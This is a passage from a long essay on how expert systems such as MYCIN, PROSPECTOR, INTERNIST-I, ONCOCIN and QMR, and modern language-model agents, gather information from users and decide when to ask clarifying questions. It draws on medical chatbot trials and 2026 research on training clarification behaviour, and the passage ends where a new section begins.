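Today's assistants can interpret answers such as "A meningeal inflammation that is probably of infectious origin", as well as many of the replies that Finin and colleagues wanted expert systems to accept. For example, a user who is asked whether they are a senior citizen may reply "I'm 62 years old" because they do not know what age the program uses as the cutoff. A user who is asked whether they deleted all the files for a project may have deleted only some of them. Answering "no" would be correct but could suggest that all the files are still there, so the user may instead reply "I deleted the .LISP files". A language model can interpret that reply, whereas a program that expects yes or no has to reject it. Ordinary conversation no longer requires the list of expected values, the synonym dictionary or the spelling corrector.

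This flexibility can hide misunderstandings. MYCIN rejected answers it did not recognise and printed its spelling corrections, so the user could see at least some of its difficulties. A language model can find a plausible reading for almost any wording. If someone writes that their mother's kidneys are "stable", an assistant may continue with the wrong meaning, and the error will go unnoticed unless the assistant states how it understood the word.

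Free text also leaves the user to decide which facts to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied the effects in a randomised experiment, released as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reported that they recruited 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and used ten medical scenarios. According to Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), doctors developed the scenarios, which included a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to identify a possible cause of the symptoms and choose what to do. Some used a language model, while a control group used traditional sources of information.

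*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models evidently had enough medical knowledge for these cases, but most participants did not get the right answer from their conversations with them.

The conversations provide part of the explanation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2026). The models also sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information. Thirty conversations are too few to show how much each problem contributed. Some participants may also have received the right answer and not accepted it, and the overall scores do not distinguish that failure from the others.

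The participants left out facts that the scenarios had given them, so few of the reasons in the table above would apply. They probably omitted details because they did not know which ones mattered and nothing made them go through the details one by one. Real patients might do better, since they know their own symptoms and have more at stake, or worse, since they have to notice the symptoms and put them into words without a doctor's description to work from.

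The models in the study are well behind those of late 2026, but better medical knowledge alone could not close most of the gap, because the older models already scored almost 95% when they had the whole scenario. Newer models would have to get better at drawing out missing facts and at making their advice clear. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* calls the underlying problem the "preformulation gap". Benchmarks usually present a case that someone has already put into words, so a high score is little evidence of how a model will perform when a patient has to do that. The paper also tested models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with and without a short instruction aimed at this stage. It described the test as a structured demonstration, and the test did not repeat the trial by Bean and colleagues.

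Extra information can also cause problems. The same paper reports an evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for health questions. In more than half of true emergencies, it advised getting medical attention within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, if the description mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6). MYCIN had no parameter for a relative's opinion, so such a remark could not have influenced its advice directly, but it could have affected how the physician answered.

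MYCIN's fixed interview prevented some omissions. A physician who did not think to mention a stiff neck would still be asked about it in question 15. But MYCIN might not have done better than a language model with the participants in the 2025 study, because many of MYCIN's questions required a physician's judgement and it had few ways to help someone who could not answer them.

Symptom checkers still use structured interviews. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* examined 116,890 sessions completed between January and August 2025 on Symptomate, a free public website. Visitors chose between a traditional questionnaire and a conversation with a language model, so differences between the two groups might reflect who preferred each format. Comparing the groups therefore cannot establish which format gets a fuller account of the same person's symptoms.

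## When a question is worth asking

A program that lacks a fact can ask the user for it, assume a value or go on without one. MYCIN's builders settled most of these choices in advance by marking which parameters to ask about first, and the program then gathered nearly everything its rules could use. Other builders tried to make a program decide whether a question was worth asking. The same choice arises with language models when an agent receives an incomplete request.

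### How PROSPECTOR and INTERNIST-I chose questions

PROSPECTOR, the SRI program for assessing ore deposits, ranked its rules before using them. According to *Natural Language Interactions with Artificial Experts*, it gave priority to rules whose conclusions could most affect its ultimate goals. It could do this because each rule carried two numbers, one for how much the presence of the evidence raised the odds of the conclusion and one for how much its absence lowered them.

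Suppose the odds that a site matches a certain type of deposit are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. One rule multiplies the odds by 20 if a particular mineral is present and by 0.5 if it is absent, so the geologist's answer will move the probability to 69% or 5%. Another rule, about the rock's texture, multiplies the odds by 1.2 or 0.9. Either answer leaves the probability between 9% and 12%, so the program should ask about the mineral first.

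The builders also marked each item as "askable" or "unaskable", so PROSPECTOR never had to decide whether to ask for a fact or infer it. Geologists could start a session by volunteering simple statements about the rocks and minerals at a site, which the program used to choose a deposit model to pursue.

In the uranium trial for the Department of Energy, some answers could matter much more than others. When different geologists' data led to very different scores for Northwest Gillette, Gaschnig compared the results section by section. One main section of the model scored between 3.80 and 4.67 whichever geologist supplied the data. Another scored 0.04 with one geologist's answers and 3.92 and 4.79 with the others'. In some cases, such a comparison could trace a disagreement to a few key questions, and the geologists could settle those and ignore their other differences. Small errors also tended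 to have little effect, since changing the certainty of the inputs by 10% changed the certainty of the conclusions by only 1.2%.

The geologists in that trial filled in a questionnaire that listed everything the model might use, so they did not benefit from the program's ability to choose questions. They used a questionnaire because most geologists had little experience with computers, and a remote site might have no connection to one. Work on PROSPECTOR lasted until 1983, according to *Numerical Mineral Deposit Models*, and the US Geological Survey later developed a successor, Prospector II.

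INTERNIST-I, the Pittsburgh program for diagnosing difficult cases, chose its questions partly by how much the answers would cost to obtain. When it was trying to rule out diseases from a long list, it asked only for what a physician could learn from the patient's history or a physical examination. Once a few diseases remained, it could request more expensive procedures to tell them apart. To confirm a single disease, it could request anything, including a biopsy.

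Asking simple questions before ordering expensive tests makes sense because, early on, most of those tests would concern diseases that a question could soon rule out. A biopsy is easier to justify when its result may settle the diagnosis. The patient bore much of the burden of testing, in discomfort and risk, while the physician at the terminal only had to type in the result.

### What a question costs the user

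Finin and colleagues objected that most expert systems chose their questions without considering the person who had to answer. A question could bear heavily on the conclusion and still be a bad one to ask, if the user would not understand it or would probably get the answer wrong. They suggested that a program estimate three costs:

1. the work of understanding the question
2. the work of getting the information
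3. the work of communicating it to the program

They also ranked ways of getting information by difficulty. Observations are fairly easy, tests are harder, and questions that depend on the user's prior knowledge are much harder still. If equipment has failed, the user can answer "Is it plugged in?" at a glance, and the answer may solve the problem. Finding out whether the battery works takes a test, but the answer could be just as valuable.

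A program that considered only the user's effort would sometimes choose badly. "Are you an alcoholic?" is easy to understand and takes one word to answer, but many people will not answer it accurately. Finin and colleagues therefore wanted the program to also consider how reliable the answer would be. Asking several questions about when and how much a person drinks takes longer but may produce better information. One of their example questions is whether the patient drinks as much as a bottle a day, which gives a heavy drinker something to deny, as in the reply "No, not that much, only 5 or 6 shots."

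Sometimes the program does not need the answer. Finin and colleagues proposed that it work through the consequences of each possible value, since all of them might lead to the same advice. In one of their dialogues, a user does not know their mother's Rh factor (part of her blood type), so the program suggests asking her and continues in the meantime. KNOBS, a program for planning missions, asked users only for preferences, and users who did not want to state one could let it compute a suitable value.

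The paper presented the three costs as one possible approach, but it included no formula for combining them and no test of a program that used them. It was also vague about where the estimates would come from. A program would need some information about what a particular user knew, and few programs of the time recorded any.

### Measuring the value of an answer

Expected information gain puts a number on one part of the problem, which is how much an answer is likely to reduce uncertainty. It uses a measure of uncertainty called entropy. If the possible goals have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

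H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is uncertainty measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking it minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

Suppose someone tells an agent to cancel "my meeting with Sam". The calendar has meetings with Sam Ortiz on Tuesday and Wednesday, and with Sam Lee on Thursday and Friday. If all four are equally likely to be the one the user means, the agent's uncertainty is 2 bits.

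| Question | Average uncertainty left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Which day is it? | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Which Sam is it? | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Is it the one on Tuesday? | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Do you want to cancel a meeting? | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The question about Tuesday has a one in four chance of a yes, which leaves no uncertainty, and a three in four chance of a no, which leaves three equally likely meetings, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. On average, 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits remain after the answer.

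Unreliable answers reduce the gain. If the user mixes up the two surnames one time in five, "Which Sam is it?" yields only 0.28 bits, much less than the narrower question about Tuesday. The formula can account for the reliability that Finin and colleagues cared about if someone can estimate how often users will be wrong.

The formula leaves out the three drawbacks and whether the uncertainty matters. Suppose the user had asked which room the meeting is in, and all four meetings are in the same room. The agent would still gain 2 bits by asking "Which day is it?", but it could have answered without asking. To decide whether to ask, the agent also has to consider how much harm a wrong guess would do and how much trouble the question would cause.

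### Teaching language models to ask

An agent usually cannot do this calculation directly, because nobody can list everything a user might want and every reply they might give. Two methods from 2026 avoid this problem by training on examples where the correct goal or answer is already known. In both methods, a model asks a question and a simulated user replies. The question's score is how much the reply raises the probability that a model assigns to the known answer. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring questions more common.

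Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model solely to ask questions that clarify what a request means. It worked alongside an agent handling customer requests in a simulated shop or airline. After the agent used a software tool, the small model could ask the user a question or stay silent. Silence scored zero, but a question could score below zero if the exchange only added distracting text.

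Before training, the small model asked an average of 4.2 questions per task, and the agent succeeded in 14.9% of tasks, slightly less than the 15.4% it managed with no questions. After training, the model asked 1.3 questions and success rose to 17.8%. Across five different agents, the trained model raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%. The gains are modest, and the airline test had only 50 tasks, so each task counted for two percentage points. But the training examples all came from the shop, so an improvement in the airline tasks is more convincing.

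The researchers also tried rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good. The resulting model did as well in the shop, but its success rate in the airline tasks fell to 8%, compared with 14.3% without any questions. Evidently, a question can look sensible without helping the agent learn what the user wants.

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model with CIGAsk, a method that uses separate rewards to teach what to ask and when to ask. The reward for what to ask measured how much the user's reply raised the probability of the right answer. The reward for when to ask was 0.3 if the model asked about an ambiguous request, -0.3 if it failed to ask about an ambiguous request or asked about a clear one, and zero if it answered a clear request directly.

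In one example, a user with a table of company accounts for 2018 and 2019 asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" without giving a year. A model given only instructions to clarify asks for more context, the user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong figure. The trained model asks which period the user means and answers correctly.

On 1,952 test questions about financial documents, the main version of CIGAsk asked for clarification in 87% of ambiguous cases and 26% of clear ones. Removing the reward for when to ask lowered the rate in ambiguous cases to 17%. Removing the reward for what to ask had less effect on how often the model asked, but made its answers after a clarification less accurate.

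Asking for clarification on 26% of clear questions produces more unneeded clarifications than needed ones, because only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. At these rates, 1,000 questions would lead to about 140 clarifications that users needed and 218 that they did not. A different model, Gemma-2-9B, given the same training, asked in 81% of ambiguous cases and only 3% of clear ones, which comes to about 130 needed clarifications and 26 unneeded ones.

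The two methods differ in which model scores the questions. Deng and colleagues used the model in training to score its own questions. Li and colleagues used a fixed copy, and when they switched to the model in training, the accuracy score for its answers fell from 0.795 to 0.607 out of 1. They attributed the drop to the standard shifting as the model changed. The success of the first method does not refute this explanation, because the tasks were different, but it suggests that a fixed copy is not always necessary.

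Both methods also depend on the simulated user. If it reveals everything in response to a vague question, a model can earn a high score without learning to ask anything specific, so Deng and colleagues made theirs give information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. Li and colleagues tested the effect of a simulated user that gives poor answers by replacing GPT-4o with a much smaller model, which matched the intended meaning in only one of the eight replies they checked. It might answer "Which period?" with "Fiscal Year 2019" when the intended period was the first quarter to the second.

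The model trained with this poor partner, whose answers were usually wrong, asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. Asking less was reasonable with that partner but would work poorly for a competent user. Real users vary far more than one simulated user does, and a model trained with an unusually cooperative partner could overestimate how much it will learn by asking.

Developers can also change an agent's behaviour through its instructions, without training. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents rate how incomplete a request was before each action, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (missing critical details). At 0.5 or above, the agent had to ask for clarification. Keeping this rating separate from the agent's confidence in its next action helped, since an agent can be unsure of an action only because the task is hard.

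The rating does not measure information gain, because the agent does not estimate what it would learn from a reply. Its value also varied a great deal between models. In shopping tasks where Matsnev had removed details from half the requests, GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of the incomplete ones and GPT-5.1 asked about 10%. Average success across all the tests was 27.0% with the rating and 28.6% with the simplest instructions, possibly because the agents spent some of their reasoning on judging the request instead of doing the task. An agent that asked about an incomplete request also received the whole original request, which is more than a real user would provide, so the experiment tested whether agents asked at the right times but not whether they could ask useful questions.

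### When extra questions stopped helping

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied software tasks, where automated tests can check whether an agent has done what the user wanted. They had GPT-5 take real reports of software problems and remove some information, such as an error message or the steps that triggered the fault. The resulting requests were underspecified, meaning that they left open which of several outcomes the user wanted. Across 700 of these requests, the agent succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% when it had the full report.

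In a further test on 250 reports, separate models could ask questions before the agent started work. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full report.

| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, a small model trained for this job | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

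GPT-5 and CLARITI did about equally well, differing by three tasks, but CLARITI asked far fewer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had trained it to avoid questions that the report already answered or that the user could not answer, and to favour information that had been most useful to the agent. Error messages ranked as the most useful, although the ranking was uncertain. About 26% of CLARITI's questions concerned errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

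In a comparison of longer and shorter sets of questions, success levelled off as the number of questions grew, and the user could answer a smaller share of them. A person reporting a bug can usually supply an error message or a version number but probably cannot say in what order the program's internal components run. In one case, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user could not answer, GPT-5 nano asked only for information that was already in the report, and CLARITI asked nothing.

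Training a version of CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions cut its success rate to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues concluded that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the information the agent works from. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small a change to explain the whole drop, and even the full version of CLARITI mostly asked questions the simulated user could not answer.

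Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the maximum number of questions. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions allowed to over 21% at a moderate limit, then flattened or declined at higher limits. The decline was clearest in the airline tasks.

In both studies, the simulated user never got bored or gave up, however many questions the model asked. The levelling off therefore came from the questions themselves and the text they added, not from the burdens on users that Finin and colleagues described. With real users, those burdens would probably make the best number of questions lower. However, a real user may know things that the original report left out. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted questions about such things as unanswerable, so their figures may understate what a person could have supplied.

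### Agents that assumed or noticed nothing

Deep research agents search for documents over many steps and write long reports with citations. A misunderstanding at the start can waste all that work. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three of these agents would notice that a request was incomplete.

Wen and colleagues wanted the omissions to be realistic, so they first collected 203 pairs of requests from three junior researchers. Each pair contained a first attempt and the final wording that got a satisfactory answer. In 176 pairs, the final version included information missing from the first, most often the scope of the question (such as a period or population), a precise technical term, or a preference about the answer. The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing tests.

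They sorted the agents' behaviour into three categories. An agent could ask the user for clarification, state an assumption and proceed, or show no sign of noticing that anything was missing. These are the results for one of the tests, ResearchQA, after the team had removed all the kinds of detail that each question contained:

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
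|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The agents were even less likely to ask about smaller omissions. When only the scope was missing, GPT-5.4 asked in 1.7% of cases and the others never did. Yet losing the scope alone lowered all three agents' quality scores by about a fifth, and losing all the details lowered them by 60% or more. Wen and colleagues scored each report against the original, complete question, which the agent had never seen. The scores therefore measure well what the user missed out on, but an agent could score low despite giving a perfectly good answer to the question it received.

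Stating an assumption did not reliably help. In three of the four kinds of incomplete request, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that had apparently noticed nothing. The stated assumptions may not have caused this difference, because agents may have noticed the problem mainly in especially vague requests, which would have been the hardest to answer well anyway. Users can also see and correct a stated assumption, a benefit that the quality score does not capture. The study did not continue the conversations, so it did not measure how much quality users could have recovered by correcting an assumption or answering a question.

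The agents that asked no questions had to fill the gaps in the request themselves. When a request gave less detail, fewer of the words in their searches came from the user, and more came from neither the user nor any document the agents had found. Wen and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents were relying more on what they had learned in training.

In one example, the full question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The citations would have given a reader little warning of such a change of subject, because in the two agents that Wen and colleagues could check, the share of cited documents that supported the text did not change significantly when details were missing.

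## Programs that let the user lead

In MYCIN's sample session, a physician who had noticed a stiff neck would have had to answer 14 other questions before the program asked about it. Users objected to such waits, which resulted from the builders' decision to avoid interpreting English. In the late 1970s and 1980s, several research groups built programs that gave users some of the control over the consultation.

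### BAOBAB and the opening description

Alain Bonnet, a postdoctoral fellow from France, took up the complaint while visiting the Stanford group in the mid-1970s. *Strategies for Understanding Structured English* describes the result, an experimental program called BAOBAB. It let a physician type a summary of the patient in ordinary medical English, turned the summary into facts MYCIN could use, and passed them on for a standard consultation.

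Bonnet simplified the language problem by relying on the way physicians summarise cases. They usually give the date and reason for admission, then the patient's name and age, then symptoms, the physical examination and laboratory results. BAOBAB had seven templates, or schemata, for topics like these. The patient schema had places for name, age, sex, race, weight and height, and listed the values each could take. When the physician moved on to symptoms, the program closed this schema, because physicians were unlikely to mention a patient's sex while listing symptoms. It then asked for the name or age if the physician had left either out.

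About 200 grammar rules connected the physician's wording to the schemata. One rule matched a patient, a verb such as "complained of", a symptom and a time, as in "Napoleon complained of severe headache 3 days ago". The program would reject "The boat complained of headache", because a boat cannot be a patient. It tried the rules for the current topic first, so a disorganised summary took longer to process.

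BAOBAB also delayed some of its questions in case the physician was about to answer them. For example, a mention of a lumbar puncture, which draws off fluid from around the spinal cord, led the program to expect laboratory results. In one of Bonnet's sessions, the user describes a 19-year-old with a rash and lethargy and adds that he had a lumbar puncture. The program waits until the user types BYE before asking four questions about the fluid. Its questions filled gaps in the account the physician had already given, rather than producing the whole account as MYCIN's did.

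After each statement, the program printed its interpretation of what the physician had typed. This exposed some mistakes. A user in another session entered a white cell count of 12300, forgetting that the program expected the count in thousands. BAOBAB asked whether the count was really 12300 thousand, and the user corrected it to 12.3.

At the end, BAOBAB listed the values it had assumed for facts that the physician had not mentioned. For example, it assumed that the patient was alert, since a physician would normally have reported anything else. If a value depended on a test, such as a chest X-ray, the program recorded it as unknown, which might remind the physician that a result was available. Bonnet considered stating these assumptions mandatory because MYCIN might later use them to reach a diagnosis. Few of the research agents that Wen and colleagues tested in 2026 stated their assumptions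 when a request was incomplete.

A long list of assumptions is hard to check, however. One of Bonnet's sessions ends with 18 of them, and the user corrects one, telling the program that the patient has had surgery. The list also includes the assumption that the patient does not have a rash, although the user had earlier reported petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) on the face and shoulders, and BAOBAB had confirmed that it was recording them as a rash. The user ends the session without correcting the contradiction.

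*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* reports that BAOBAB never performed well enough for the Stanford group to add it to MYCIN. Bonnet thought the program would need better clues for choosing the right schema when it read longer texts with symptoms pointing to several infections. It also ignored some facts that could help a physician early in a diagnosis, such as the patient's occupation or an infection in the family.

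Even if BAOBAB had worked perfectly, it would have let users lead only in supplying facts about the case, as PROSPECTOR did, because MYCIN's goal would still have been fixed.

### ONCOCIN and the clinic's own form

ONCOCIN, the Stanford program for cancer treatment, gave physicians more freedom without having to interpret their sentences. The physicians worked from experimental treatment plans called protocols, and their clinic had for years recorded each visit in a dated column on a paper flow sheet. ONCOCIN displayed a copy of this sheet, and physicians filled in the column for the current visit on the screen.

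They could move forward or backward, change old answers and leave most entries blank. Only the white cell count, the platelet count and information about recent radiation therapy were compulsory, because they were key to choosing the treatment. The form also solved the problem that BAOBAB could not, because the program could determine what an entry meant from its position on the sheet.

The group began designing the system in July 1979 by studying how information moved through the clinic. Programmers showed mock-ups to people with little or no computer experience, then revised the mock-ups and showed them again until everyone was satisfied. A human factors specialist recommended laying out the number keys like those on a push-button telephone, since physicians were more likely to have used a telephone than a calculator. Other keys had labels such as "Next Blank", which suggested filling in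 a paper form. Physicians could use the system independently after 30 minutes of training, and they spent 5 to 7 minutes at the terminal per visit.

Two programs made this speed possible. The Interviewer handled the screen and keyboard, while the Reasoner worked on the case in the background. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, in *ONCOCIN*, explained in 1981 that they had separated the two so that slow reasoning could not hold up a physician who was typing. Both kinds of chaining had a part in the work. Suppose a patient with Hodgkin's disease is returning after physicians aborted the previous cycle of a drug combination called MOPP:

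1. The physician chooses a task, such as getting advice on treatment. The Reasoner follows a fixed list of steps for that task: plan the therapy, choose tests, prepare any suggestions about the patient and set the time until the next visit.
2. The physician enters the blood counts. The Interviewer passes them to the Reasoner, which runs forward through the rules that use them and concludes that the counts do not call for a lower dose.
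3. The Reasoner needs the current dose level to complete the therapy plan. Working backward, it finds RULE075, which applies to the first cycle after an aborted one if the blood counts do not call for a reduction. The rule sets the dose at 75% of the previous one.
4. By the time the physician has finished the form, the Reasoner has usually finished too. The Interviewer displays the recommended dose with a brief justification, and the physician accepts or changes it.

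Unlike MYCIN, ONCOCIN could use any rule in either direction, so when the physician entered a fact early, the program could start reasoning from it before it would have asked for it. Shortliffe and colleagues also gave the program default rules, which it tried if its other methods could not produce a value. A blank entry therefore did not always stop the reasoning.

### What the physicians objected to

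In the first version, the Interviewer still interrupted physicians in the middle of the form if the Reasoner needed a fact that was not on the regular flow sheet. The physicians found this annoying, so the group moved such questions to a later part of the sheet and made them optional.

The program also required a reason whenever a physician departed from its recommended dose, even slightly. A physician might have made a small change only because a different pill size was more convenient for the patient. The oncologists on the team worked out a range for each drug within which changes were insignificant, and the program stopped requiring reasons for them. It also began to recommend the dose from the previous visit if that was acceptable, instead of a slightly different one.

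Consultation programs rarely asked users why they disagreed with the program, but ONCOCIN did. Its question could have revealed a preference, such as making the pills easier for a patient to take, but the physicians did not think a trivial change was worth explaining. The group's remedy made the program accept such changes more readily, but gave it no information about the preferences behind them.

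Some users asked for a progress note, the written record of a visit that physicians otherwise had to dictate. The group added one and put a printer near the terminal. The note saved time, and its quality depended on the data physicians entered, so they had a reason to complete entries that the program no longer required. A data manager was also present whenever the system was running to train physicians and help with problems. The group described this person's role as "particularly crucial", so the program's ease of use depended partly on a person who could talk through problems with users.

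The group formally studied how ONCOCIN affected physicians' attitudes, the completeness and accuracy of their records, and the quality of treatment decisions. When its book came out in 1984, the group was still investigating whether physicians kept fuller records than before, even though they could skip entries. The complaints are good evidence of what irritated physicians, but they don't show whether patients received better treatment. The trial was also small, covering only some of the clinic's patients and protocols.

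ONCOCIN could leave so much to the physician partly because the protocol had already settled the aim of treatment. A protocol document specified the therapies under comparison and the data to collect, and the experiment assigned each patient to a therapy at random. Physicians used judgement in unusual cases but did not choose freely among treatments. A program that let users enter facts in any order would have been much less useful if each user had wanted something different from the session.

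### Commenting on a plan

Users can reveal more about what they want by proposing a plan first. In critiquing, the program comments on the user's plan instead of producing one from scratch. Perry Miller's ATTENDING, an early critiquing program, commented on anaesthetists' plans for their patients, and a family of related programs followed.

Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe worked on a critiquing version of ONCOCIN. The original program displayed a dose, and the physician had to notice and change anything unsuitable. In the new version, the physician would enter a treatment plan and the program would comment on it, giving its own advice only if asked. A physician who knew the protocol well would no longer have to read a recommendation just to confirm an intended dose.

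MYCIN's command for comparing a physician's prescription with its own was a limited form of critiquing. But the comparison came after the full interview, so it did not affect which questions the program asked.

In its sample session, MYCIN recommended ampicillin with gentamicin. If the physician had begun by proposing ampicillin alone, a critiquing program could have focused on that difference and explained which likely bacteria ampicillin might miss. The proposal would have shown that the physician had already decided on a treatment, and which part of that decision needed discussion. None of the physician's 43 answers to MYCIN revealed such a plan.

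A user's plan can also reveal preferences that a standard interview would miss, since an interview could hardly cover them all. A travel program might ask for a destination, a date and a budget. If the traveller instead proposes an overnight train when a flight would be faster and cheaper, either the traveller cares about something besides speed and price or does not know about the flight. The program can mention the flight and ask whether the traveller prefers the train.

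The plan alone does not show whether the traveller's choice is a preference or a mistake. The traveller may dislike flying, want to sleep on the way or have looked at an old timetable. In ONCOCIN, a small change of dose could likewise have been a convenience for the patient or a typing error. A critic will annoy people who chose deliberately if it treats every difference as a mistake, but it will miss errors if it treats them all as preferences.

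TraumAID combined a rule-based expert system with a planner to assist physicians treating severely injured patients. *Critiquing*, a University of Pennsylvania report, explains that the developers considered how to communicate the program's treatment plans only after they had built and evaluated the system. They wanted to influence what physicians did and so improve what happened to patients. They tried critiquing because they hypothesised that physicians would respond better to comments on actions the physicians intended to take. That hypothesis needed testing separately from the quality of the program's plans.

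Entering a plan takes time, which is scarce in an emergency. HyperCritic, a program that van der Lei described, avoided this step by commenting on the decisions it found in physicians' own medical records. Physicians who already kept records did not have to answer the program's questions or type a special description for it. But a record may show that a physician prescribed a drug without showing what the physician hoped it would achieve, so a program that relies on records has to infer the purpose or judge the decision without knowing it.

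Critiquing also requires the user to have a plan. Physicians often have one, but a patient trying to make sense of new symptoms may not know the options, so asking for a plan would only replace one difficult question with another.

### QMR and the "Greek Oracle"

The builders of INTERNIST-I at Pittsburgh reached a similar view of their users. A physician had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary of about 5,000 findings, enter the relevant ones, and watch while the program slowly worked towards a diagnosis. Miller put the total time at 60 to 90 minutes. Physicians also needed an account on a research computer at Stanford to run their own cases.

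The group came to doubt the purpose of such a session as well as its length. Most clinicians kept some diagnostic ability even in a difficult case, so they seldom needed a program to take over the whole diagnosis. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that this ambitious design had contributed to the poor acceptance of diagnostic expert systems. They compared the user to someone who brings a problem to an oracle and waits for the answer. Both had helped to build such systems, and they used INTERNIST-I to describe how their attitudes had changed.

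Its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), ran on a personal computer and let the physician choose the kind of help. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes the new approach as "much more interactive and user-controlled". QMR offered help at three levels:

- As an electronic textbook, it answered questions such as which findings are most common in a disease, or which diseases closely resemble acute gout.
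- As an intermediate consultant, it combined facts about several diseases. Given a fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell measurement, it produced 135 ranked possibilities. An infection of the heart's lining came first.
- As a full consultant, it analysed a case at the level of INTERNIST-I.

The physician could also enter a suspected diagnosis and have QMR critique it against the findings in the case. The program produced three ranked lists, one of findings that the diagnosis explained, one of findings expected with it but absent, and one of findings not yet mentioned that would be good to check next.

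QMR could do all this with the knowledge base it inherited, because the disease profiles could be read in both directions, from finding to disease and from disease to finding. Each finding in a profile had an evoking strength, from 0 to 5, for how strongly it suggested the disease, and a frequency, from 1 to 5, for how often patients with the disease had it. The profile of alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking, gives fever a strength of 0 and a frequency of 4, because too many illnesses cause a fever for it to suggest this one, but most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have it. A physician who starts with a fever therefore learns almost nothing from the entry, but one who already suspects alcoholic hepatitis learns that the absence of a fever is worth noticing.

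The function a physician chose in QMR showed something about their purpose that INTERNIST-I had never recorded. A physician who asked for diseases resembling gout wanted alternatives, while one who asked QMR to screen for complications of diabetes had accepted the diagnosis and wanted to know what else to look for. Their patients might have had the same findings. As Miller describes the critique function, it tested the physician's own idea without proposing others, so a physician who wanted alternatives had to select another function.

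This arrangement worked only for users who knew what QMR could do. The project team learned how hard it was for users to gain that knowledge when it gave tutorials at meetings of the American College of Physicians. Clinicians thought the program had functions that it lacked, and were unaware of some that it had. A one-hour lecture and demonstration was not enough, even for highly capable clinicians. They needed to work on problems of their own with an experienced user beside them, and the tutorials took three half-days.

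Masarie left the university in 1990 to form a company that sold QMR, and a subsidiary of the publisher Hearst later bought it. Miller hypothesizes that sales eventually faltered because buyers got too little training to keep using the program. That fits what happened at the tutorials, but it is one builder's explanation, and the decline could have had other causes. QMR answered in seconds or minutes, compared with an hour or more per case for INTERNIST-I, but users had to learn a set of tools before they could say what they wanted.

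### Language models as a second opinion

A physician can describe a diagnosis to a language model in ordinary words and ask what is wrong with it, so the model does not need a separate function for each purpose. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general practice trainees in Germany said they typically worked out their own ideas first and then used a model to check or challenge them. One trainee said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Some also asked for diagnoses they had not considered.

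The trainees chose to use the model as a critic. It would have acted as an oracle if they had entered the symptoms at the start and asked for the answer. They could change the order of work from one patient to the next, whereas ONCOCIN's designers had to build a new version of the program to change who proposed the treatment. The trainees could also slip back into asking first when tired or short of time.

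Interviews are a good way to learn how trainees think about these tools, but they cannot establish how often the model's comments corrected a mistake or introduced one. They also cannot establish how independent a trainee's first diagnosis was. A trainee who relies on the model for a second opinion may put less effort into the first diagnosis.

Several trainees also turned to a model for reassurance. A trainee who wants reassurance about a diagnosis may type the same findings and proposed diagnosis as one who wants to know what they have overlooked. The first may be satisfied with confirmation that the diagnosis is reasonable, while the second needs a list of alternative diagnoses and the evidence that would distinguish them. A proposed diagnosis gives the model more information than the findings alone, but the model must still infer which reply the trainee wants.

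## Working out what the user wanted

Human advisers also have to work out which reply a client wants. In the 1980s several researchers studied records of advisers at work, and the conversations had little in common with MYCIN's interview.

### How callers and experts negotiated

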